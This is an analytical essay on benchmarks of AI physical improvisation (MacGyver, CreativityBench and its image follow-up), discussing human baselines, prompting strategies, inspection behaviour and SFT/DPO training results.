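A part score of 14.6% isn't possible with one answer to each of 100 tasks, so several people probably answered each one, which makes the precision of the human scores hard to judge. If people always succeeded or failed together on a task, the margin of error would be about 10 points for the object score and 7 for the part score. Chance could then explain the gap between people and the average model, but couldn't easily explain the gap between people and Qwen3-32B. The models were also scored on all 14,280 tasks rather than the same 100, so the comparison isn't direct. GPT-5.2's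 part score was 4 points lower on a sample of about 1,400 tasks, and its score on a sample of 100 could easily differ more.

In MacGyver, people's clearest advantage over models on individual answers was noticing when none of the available objects would work. That advantage can't appear here because every task has a stored answer.

### Was there too much to read, or was the stored answer debatable?

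Qian and colleagues attribute people's low scores mainly to the burden of keeping track of so many objects, parts and attributes in text. That burden could well be heavy, since the average scene has 8.5 objects with about 108 attributes each, or roughly 920 in total. If people saw the same descriptions as the models and each attribute took five words, they would have to read 4,600 words for a single task, which would take about 20 minutes, whereas someone who needed to open a parcel at home would just look around the room.

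The number of distractors affected people's scores less than the models', although longer lists should make people do much worse if reading were their main problem. The researchers attribute this to an overall burden so high that a few more objects made little difference. This is possible, since even a scene with three distractors has over 400 attributes. Annotators may also have skimmed the attributes and chosen from the names of the objects and parts, which would make the length of the descriptions matter less.

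The distractor results are weak evidence. Each of the four list lengths had only about 25 tasks, so the margin of error on each object score could be as large as 20 points, enough to hide a substantial decline.

People may often have understood the task but disagreed with the stored answer. After seeing that answer and the reasons for it, they rated its persuasiveness at only 3.58 out of 5, though it should have convinced them if they had only missed a detail on page three.

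That average probably includes the cases where the annotator had picked the stored answer in the first place. Suppose those 14.6% of answers all got a 5. The average for the rest would be:

(3.58 − 0.146 × 5) / 0.854 ≈ 3.34

This average is barely above the middle of the scale, even though the annotators had just read arguments for the stored answer and none for their own. It suggests that many disagreements were about which fix was better. But if annotators had usually thought the stored answer was wrong, we'd expect an average below 3, so some were probably persuaded that they had missed something.

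Both explanations are probably partly right, and the existing answers could help separate them. If several annotators independently chose the same part and it wasn't the stored one, the stored answer is probably not the one people find best. If their choices were scattered across the scene, they were more likely overwhelmed or guessing. A second group could then compare the annotators' choices with the stored answers, without knowing which was which or reading GPT-5.2's reasons.

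Qian and colleagues reply that the low human scores don't show that the benchmark conflicts with human reasoning. They describe the task as closer to inspecting symbols than to everyday improvisation, because people couldn't see or handle the objects. This reasonably defends the benchmark as a test of reasoning from written descriptions. But it also means that Qwen3-32B's higher score isn't evidence that it would beat a person in a real kitchen, where the person could look at the objects, as people are used to doing, instead of reading the long lists of attributes that models process easily.

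### Has anyone compared people with a newer model on MacGyver?

There doesn't seem to be a published comparison. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* tested newer models on 300 MacGyver problems, but people served only as raters. *AGC-Bench* covers 83 models released between 2024 and 2026, but its human comparison uses five tasks from a separate collection, the Creativity Assessment Platform. The top person beat the top model on those tasks.

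That result isn't directly comparable with MacGyver's "best human" score of 98.8%, because the top person in *AGC-Bench* is one individual, while MacGyver's best human is a different person for each problem, chosen after the raters had graded the answers. Since no MacGyver participant did more than five problems, we don't know how well the most inventive one would have done on the whole set.

A newer model might overtake the average participant of 2023 without improvising any better than GPT-4. If GPT-4 had recognised unsolvable problems as often as people did, and nothing else had changed, its average would have been 70.9%, compared with people's 67.8%. The best-answer score would be harder to beat, because a model would have to stop failing repeatedly on the same problems.

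Tian and colleagues released the graded answers, so researchers could fairly easily compare people with a current model. They could run the model on the same 323 problems and have new raters grade its answers alongside the human ones. Newly written problems would be safer, because the model may have been trained on the published solutions. The raters should apply the same rule to people and models, and researchers should report results for solvable and unsolvable problems separately.

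Keeping the raters from guessing whether a person or a model wrote each answer would be harder. GPT-4's answer about the aphids explains the chemistry of garlic, while the participant's begins with "Tough." Rewriting all the answers in the same plain style would help, but the rewriter would have to avoid correcting faulty steps.

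## Do prompting, inspection or training produce better fixes?

Prompts that make a model check its work have helped only some models, and only a little. Making models ask for each object's description lowered their scores considerably. Training produced by far the largest gain, more than doubling one small model's score. However, the test tasks came from the same database as the training examples.

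### Checking each step or listing each object

In 2023, Tian and colleagues tried two prompts meant to reduce the impossible steps and invented tools in GPT-4's answers. The step-checking prompt works as follows:

1. The model writes a short solution with as few steps as possible, or says that there isn't one.
2. It goes through the solution and checks whether each step is physically possible.
3. It says whether the problem is still solvable and whether the solution needs changing, then rewrites it if necessary.
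4. It repeats the check until it finds nothing to change.

The object-listing prompt needs only one answer and puts the analysis first:

1. The model lists what each object can do and whether that would be useful here. The prompt warns that some of the objects won't be.
2. It names the useful objects.
3. It writes a solution that uses them, or says that the problem can't be solved.

Suppose a model first proposes pressing the dough flat with the towel. Step-checking may then reveal that the towel is too soft. Object-listing should reveal the problem earlier, because the model would list the towel under covering and wiping, and the bottle under rolling, before making a plan.

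Tian and colleagues tested both prompts on 180 solvable MacGyver problems. The table shows the percentage-point change in GPT-4's results compared with an ordinary prompt. The last column, which the paper doesn't report, follows from the other two because the shares must add up to 100%.

| Prompt | Infeasible answers | Efficient answers | Inefficient answers and "unsolvable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-checking | −9.7 | +2.2 | +7.5 |
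| Object-listing | −4.3 | +6.5 | −2.2 |

Step-checking seems to have mostly replaced impossible fixes with clumsy ones, or with the wrong conclusion that nothing would work. Object-listing produced fewer impossible fixes and fewer clumsy ones.

The 9.7-point fall is about 17 problems. Chance is an unlikely explanation unless step-checking changed the feasibility of more than about 75 answers, some for the better and some for the worse. The other changes in the first two columns are only 4 to 12 problems each, so it's less certain that the two prompts have different strengths.

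The test also left out unsolvable problems, where GPT-4 had most often misjudged solvability. Step-checking makes the model reconsider after every check whether the problem can be solved, so it might have helped a lot with these problems, but it might also have made GPT-4 give up too often.

Step-checking didn't reduce infeasible answers from Claude 2 or Llama2-13b. When Tian and colleagues asked Llama2-13b to check an answer, it always declared the answer mistaken and blindly changed it. They suspect, plausibly, that both models were too weak at physical reasoning to find their own errors. The request may also have biased Llama2-13b towards finding a mistake, because people seldom ask for a check on an answer they're happy with.

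Object-listing improved feasibility and efficiency for all three models. It may suit weaker models better because it doesn't require them to find faults in their own answers.

### A longer procedure for a newer model

Qian and colleagues combined both ideas in one prompt for GPT-4.1-mini and piloted it on 100 MacGyver problems. The model had to state the goal, list the objects, and infer from physical properties what the relevant parts of each object could do. It then had to write a plan that named the part and affordance used in each step, and check every step against the problem's constraints.

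GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 1 to 5. Average feasibility rose from 3.44 with an ordinary prompt to 3.52 with the structured one, physical grounding rose by 0.10, and use of the available tools rose by 0.09. These gains are small, since four answers rising from 2 to 4 would raise average feasibility by 0.08.

The judge also compared the two answers to each problem directly. It preferred the structured answer for physical grounding on 47% of the problems and the ordinary answer on 41%. For tool use, the split was 38% to 28%. With only 100 problems, both splits could easily be due to chance.

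The structured answers did worse on creativity, and Qian and colleagues suggest that the procedure may restrict divergent thinking. But when they repeated the pilot with a generated picture of each scene, the structured answers did better on creativity. Because the effect changed direction, it is probably best treated as unproven. In the version with pictures, the judge's instructions also labelled which prompt had produced each answer and always put the structured answer second, and either could have biased the comparison.

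Qian and colleagues conclude from the text pilot that models lack object knowledge they can flexibly recombine, not a procedure for reasoning. The pilot is weak evidence for this because the ordinary prompt was already fairly structured. It told GPT-4.1-mini to respect physical constraints, list the tools it used and explain how it had handled each constraint. A bare request for a solution might have left more room for improvement.

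Reasoning learned in training seems to help more than a procedure in the prompt, judging by *Automated Creativity Evaluation*, where built-in reasoning greatly improved Qwen3-32B's feasibility.

### Structured reasoning and randomness on CreativityBench

Qian and colleagues also tried a structured prompt on a 10% sample of CreativityBench (about 1,400 tasks). The table gives the part scores. Its last two columns are for the inspection setting, in which models have to ask for each object's description.

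| Model | Ordinary prompt | Structured reasoning | Inspection | Average turns during inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.2% | 14.0% | 8.3% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 14.0% | 12.8% | 5.5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 12.0% | 11.1% | 3.9% | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.9% | 25.9% | 7.0% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.4% | 23.9% | 8.8% | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.1% | 15.4% | 5.6% | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 19.5% | 23.0% | 4.7% | 7.9 |
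| Ministral-3-14B | 19.3% | 23.2% | 6.4% | 5.4 |

Structured reasoning changed the scores of the GPT and Qwen3 models by about a point or less. Llama and Ministral gained 3 to 4 points, which is nearly a fifth of their original scores and slightly more than the margin of error we'd expect if the tasks were independent. Theirs are the clearest gains, although Qian and colleagues call the gains marginal and mention the Qwen family in particular.

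They suggest that a model often commits to one object early, and that a structured procedure then makes it elaborate on that object instead of going back to compare others. This would explain the small gains, but they don't test it. One test would be to make the model write down the best use of every object before choosing one, as in Tian and colleagues' object-listing prompt.

A higher temperature makes a model's answers more random. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 and 1.0 generally lowered scores for smaller models such as the Qwen3 family and slightly raised them for larger ones such as GPT-5.2. The smaller models more often named objects or parts that weren't in the scene.

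Qian and colleagues infer that sampling many answers at a high temperature may not reliably help either. The test doesn't establish this, because it measured how good a typical answer is, not whether a varied set of answers contains a good one. On MacGyver, the best of about four answers from GPT-4 was correct far more often than its average answer. Repeated sampling could therefore help even if the typical answer got slightly worse, provided there was a way to pick out the good one.

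### What happens when models have to ask?

In the inspection setting, a model requests the descriptions one at a time instead of receiving them all at once, so it decides what to look at and when to stop. This is a little closer to how a person searches a kitchen drawer, although a person can rule out most of the contents at a glance.

All eight models did worse, and the average part score fell from 17.9% to 6.3%. If the final answer counts as a turn, five of the eight asked for fewer than three descriptions on average, although an average scene has 8.5 objects.

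Qian and colleagues conclude that models guess early and seldom gather enough evidence to revise their guesses. GPT-5.2 had read the stored object's description in only 8.3% of the cases where it got both the object and the part wrong.

This explanation fits GPT-5.2 better than it fits Llama. From the published figures, we estimate that GPT-5.2 picked the right part 14% to 25% of the time once it had read the stored object's description, which is at least as good as its ordinary score. This estimate may be generous, because GPT-5.2 may have asked mainly about objects in the easier tasks. Llama read the right description in about two thirds of the tasks but then picked the right part only an estimated 6% of the time, compared with 19.5% when it received everything at once.

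GPT-5 Nano's results resemble Llama's. Both models looked at plenty of objects, so their problem must be something other than stopping too soon, such as difficulty keeping track of a long exchange or comparing descriptions that arrive separately. A simple experiment would make every model request all the descriptions before answering. If scores then returned to their ordinary level, stopping too soon would be the main cause.

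In 70% of the tasks where GPT-5.2 picked the right part, it hadn't asked about that object, so it couldn't have used the object's description and presumably relied on names and general knowledge.

EscapeBench, a 2024 benchmark by Cheng Qian and colleagues, tests models more interactively by putting them in simulated escape rooms, where they must explore at length to discover unusual uses for objects.

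### Pictures instead of descriptions

MM-CreativityBench, Qian and colleagues' image-based follow-up from May 2026, also requires models to decide what to inspect. It has 333 test tasks built from CreativityBench's database. GPT-5.4 drafted the tasks, and people checked every one and rewrote or discarded the poor ones. The original benchmark received a much less thorough check.

The model starts with a generated picture of the whole scene. At each turn it can inspect an object to get a picture of it and a list of its parts, or inspect a part to get a close-up. If a picture leaves a property unclear, such as whether something is hollow, a short note states it. When the model is ready, it names an object and a part and explains how to use them.

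The best untrained model was Qwen3-VL-32B, a version of Qwen3 that accepts images, with a part score of 24.0%. GPT-5.4 scored 19.2%, and the other six models in the main comparison scored between 15.0% and 19.2%. Qwen3-VL-32B's lead over GPT-5.4 is only 16 tasks, so it could be due to chance.

Qwen3-VL-32B inspected an average of 4.8 objects per task, while GPT-5.4 inspected 1.7. Qian and colleagues argue that searching isn't the main problem, because models often inspect the right object and still choose the wrong part. For example, Qwen3-VL-32B had inspected the stored object in 75% of the tasks where it chose a different one.

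Their figures for parts suggest that searching matters more than this. When Qwen3-VL-32B chose the wrong part, it had looked at a close-up of the stored part only 11% of the time. We estimate that it chose the stored part in about three quarters of the tasks where it had looked at that close-up. But a model may zoom in only on parts it is already likely to choose, in which case the close-up doesn't cause the choice. Showing the model close-ups of the stored part and several others would help to separate these explanations.

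Scores on MM-CreativityBench often fell when the scene was full of similar objects, whereas distractors similar to the stored object helped models on the text benchmark. Models also did not consistently do better on more typical uses in MM-CreativityBench, although they generally took more turns on them. On the text benchmark, common uses were easier than rare ones.

Qian and colleagues attribute both results to ambiguity. Several objects in a scene may serve a typical use, and a model that can't distinguish fine physical details can't identify the best one. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the same ambiguity had a different effect in text.

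This may be because a model reading CreativityBench sees every description at once, so it can get the idea for the use it needs from a similar object. In the image version, the model has to inspect that object before it can learn much about it. The human checks may also have made scenes with dissimilar objects easier. If some of CreativityBench's "dissimilar" objects were good alternatives, people would have removed many of them from the new tasks.

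The difference could also be partly noise. If the 333 tasks are split evenly, each of the three similarity groups has 111 tasks, which gives a model's score a margin of error of about 7 points. Each typicality level has about 60 tasks, which gives a margin of about 10 points. Finding the same pattern in several models doesn't fully rule out noise, because they all took the same tasks, and if the tasks at one level happen to be hard, they will probably be hard for every model.

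### Training a model to look before answering

Qian and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, using 868 further tasks from the database. They started with supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce worked examples. Each example keeps a list of things to inspect:

1. The example starts with a ranked list of promising objects.
2. It inspects the object at the top of the list. If the database says that any of its parts could do something like the job, those parts go to the top of the list.
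3. It inspects each of those parts and decides whether it would work.
4. When nothing is left to inspect, it compares the parts that passed and chooses the stored one.

GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning for each step. Its prompt included the relevant properties and the stored answer, along with an instruction to write as if it were working things out normally.

The researchers then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Both responses in a pair were for the same point in a task. The preferred response was GPT-5.4's well-informed one. For the rejected response, they asked GPT-5.4 to write something fluent but wrong, for example by imagining properties that the picture doesn't support. They also tried a milder version, in which GPT-5.4 wrote the rejected response without hints.

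In its standard form, DPO minimises this quantity for each pair:

loss = −ln σ(β[(ln p⁺ − ln p⁺₀) − (ln p⁻ − ln p⁻₀)])

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities the model now gives to the preferred and rejected responses, and p⁺₀ and p⁻₀ are the probabilities it gave them before this stage. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model can usefully move from where it started.

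When training starts, the term in square brackets is 0, so the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises ln p⁺ by 5 and lowers ln p⁻ by 5. The term is then 10, and the loss falls to about 0.31. Because both responses are fluent and follow the required format, the model can't reduce the loss much just by learning to write well.

| Training | 4B part score | 4B average turns | 8B part score | 8B average turns |
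|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 18.9 | 19.2% | 13.5 |
| Worked examples only | 20.4% | 17.9 | 27.3% | 15.6 |
| Preferences only, against answers without hints | 20.1% | 31.7 | 25.8% | 18.5 |
| Preferences only, against deliberately wrong answers | 24.0% | 12.8 | 26.1% | 9.1 |
| Worked examples, then preferences against deliberately wrong answers | 41.7% | 6.2 | 39.3% | 8.1 |

Together, the two stages raised the 4B model from 52 correct tasks out of 333 to 139, a change far too large to be chance. The combined gain of 26 points is about twice the sum of the gains from each stage alone (4.8 and 8.4 points). Qian and colleagues think that the worked examples teach the model to inspect in an orderly way and the preferences teach it which evidence not to trust.

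Most of the improvement was in choosing the right part of an object. When the untrained 4B model picked the right object, it also picked the right part 40% of the time, and training raised this to 72%. In one task, damp hair and soap block a sink's narrow overflow slot. The untrained 4B model chose a razor blade, and the untrained 8B model chose the blade of a beard trimmer. The trained 4B model chose the trimmer's plastic guard comb, which can rake the slot without cutting anyone.

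Part of the gain from training may come from learning how to take the test. Before training, the 4B model inspected the same part more than once in 46.9% of tasks, and it sometimes used all 50 turns without settling on an answer. Worked examples alone greatly reduced this repetition but raised the model's score by only 4.8 points, so avoiding repetition can't be the main explanation for the gain.

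The result also held up fairly well with a stricter answer format. The fully trained 4B model scored 38.4% and the 8B model 34.5%.

### Does the training teach improvisation in general?

The gains show that the models learned something they could apply to new tasks, rather than simply memorising the answers. Qian and colleagues report that the training and test sets share no scenes, objects or parts, and the models couldn't consult the database during the test.

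It isn't clear, however, how different the training and test objects were. The database contains many versions of the same household item, and an appendix describes the two sets more loosely, as having separate tasks and images. If "no shared objects" allows a dry sponge in training and a damp one in the test, the trained model had a considerable advantage.

Even with completely different objects, the worked examples and the test depend on the same database. It determined which parts were worth inspecting in the examples and supplied the correct answers in the test. A model could therefore improve by learning to judge physical properties, or by learning what the database tends to count as the best answer. The more accurate the database is, the more these two kinds of learning overlap.

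In another published case, training raised the score without clearly producing a better fix. A metal towel hook is pressing into a painted bathroom wall, and the task is to find a small protector for the paint. The untrained 8B model chose a microfibre towel and scored zero. The trained one earned a point by choosing the stored answer, the rubber pads from the ends of a shower curtain rod. Qian and colleagues point out that the pads are less likely to slip, but a folded towel would probably protect the paint too, and using it wouldn't mean removing the grips from the rod.

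The fully trained 4B model inspected only 1.8 parts per task, down from 4.4, although the worked examples show every promising part being inspected. Qian and colleagues see this as more purposeful exploration, but the model might instead have learned that certain kinds of part are usually correct, which would let it skip most of the inspection.

We could test this by showing the trained model only the scene and the objects, without telling it what anyone needed. It should then pick the stored part no more often than by chance. A score well above chance would mean that the model had learned patterns in how the tasks were built.

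Qian and colleagues present the benchmark as a controlled test of one kind of creativity and don't claim it covers creativity in general. They have already made pictures for 100 MacGyver problems, which would be a good test of whether the training carries over. Raters could compare the fixes from before and after training without knowing which model wrote each one. Any fix that works counts in MacGyver, so a higher share of feasible answers there couldn't come only from learning the preferences built into the database.
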